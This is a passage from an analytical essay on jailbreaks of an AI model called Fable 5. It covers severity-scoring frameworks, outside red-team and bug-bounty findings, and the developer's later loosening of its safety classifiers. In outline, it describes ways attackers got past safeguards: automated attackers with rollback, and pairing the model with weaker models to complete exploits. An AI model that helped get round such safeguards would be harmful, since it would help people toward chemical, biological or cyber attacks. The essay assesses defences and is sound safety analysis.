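Neither scheme has a score for how attackers will adapt to a fix. Anthropic's assessors may raise a jailbreak's level if a fix will take a long time to build, but that is different from how long the fix will last. CNAS comes closer, because it would have officials reproduce variants of each jailbreak and meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage.

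It would also be useful to report the share of a jailbreak's variants that the proposed defence stops in testing. Suppose two jailbreaks are both rated CJS-2. If the defence against the first stops 95 per cent of variants and the defence against the second stops 20 per cent, the first defence is probably safe to deploy at once, while the second may need more work before attackers see it.

The June jailbreak also shows how far a response can differ from what a severity score would suggest. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 on the company's own scale, however widely it spread. Anthropic still spent about two weeks building a defence and accepted more false alarms, because the government disagreed with its assessment. A shared scale might have narrowed that disagreement, but the two sides would still have had to agree on what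 weaker models could do.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*), released the first version of a common framework for grading jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws, and describes grades for capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These grades again measure how bad a jailbreak is, which is useful for deciding what to fix first but of little use for predicting how long a fix will hold.

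### Did attackers get round the new classifier?

People had claimed other jailbreaks of Fable 5 before the suspension. OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes one by a well-known jailbreaker shortly after launch. Anthropic replied that it was not a true jailbreak because it had not got past the separate classifiers. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty, said it already had 11 jailbreaks that worked on the model. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such findings, and the count doesn't measure how harmful the jailbreaks were. But the company tests new models against techniques that have worked before. If its figure is right, at least some of the techniques that got past Fable 5's safeguards existed before attackers had encountered those safeguards, which weakens the case for premise 1.

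Tests after the model's return were mostly favourable. At the end of July the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compared the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each. This is better evidence than Anthropic's own figures because an outside group tested all four models under the same conditions. But an attacker blocked by Fable 5 could cheaply jailbreak one of the weaker models instead, so the public benefited less from the block than Anthropic's figures suggest.

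Anthropic reported similar results in July for Claude Opus 5, whose safeguards performed about as well as Fable 5's in internal tests. Contractors from Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking the safeguards and completed one task, using a method that Anthropic did not expect to work widely. Two other firms completed no tasks.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model reports another 74 hours of attacks by Trajectory Labs, with over 6,500 requests. The testers obtained no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, although four sessions produced one when the testers also used a weaker model. In a separate test by Gray Swan, an automated attacker obtained useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

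Anthropic says that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. "Critical" is only the top level of its scale, so less severe jailbreaks may exist. These tests suggest that the safeguards as a whole did not collapse within weeks of a visible patch. However, none of the tests isolates the June classifier by attacking it with altered versions of the Amazon technique, so they cannot be used to estimate *b* for the patch itself.

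Good results over a few dozen hours may also be a poor guide to results against more persistent attackers. Gray Swan later launched a public tracker of AI risks, which found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

### Anthropic relaxes its own safeguards

Anthropic told Axios in June that it was being conservative at first and would adjust the safeguards over time. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that sent about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1.

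Part of the 60 per cent comes from a change in the rules, so the figure overstates how much more accurate the classifiers became. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, as Opus 5 already did, because Anthropic believes this helps defenders more than attackers. It still blocks exploit development and the search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, where the person searching is more likely to be an attacker. Even after the change, its safeguards trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

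The relaxation did not obviously make serious attacks easier. Fable 5.1 resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 did. The attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model and can go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards block it. Anthropic started with strict safeguards and loosened them later, which is the opposite of saving a defence for more dangerous times. Users had many needless blocks over the summer, but attackers never had a period when a known technique worked freely.

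The new rules also allow much of what the Amazon researchers obtained in June. Gray Swan's automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrated them, but Anthropic did not count this as a failure because its policy now permits both. Two months after deploying the June classifier, Anthropic had stopped trying to prevent much of the behaviour the classifier was built to block. If Anthropic had saved the classifier for the autumn, when it had a more capable model to protect, there would have been little left for the classifier to block.
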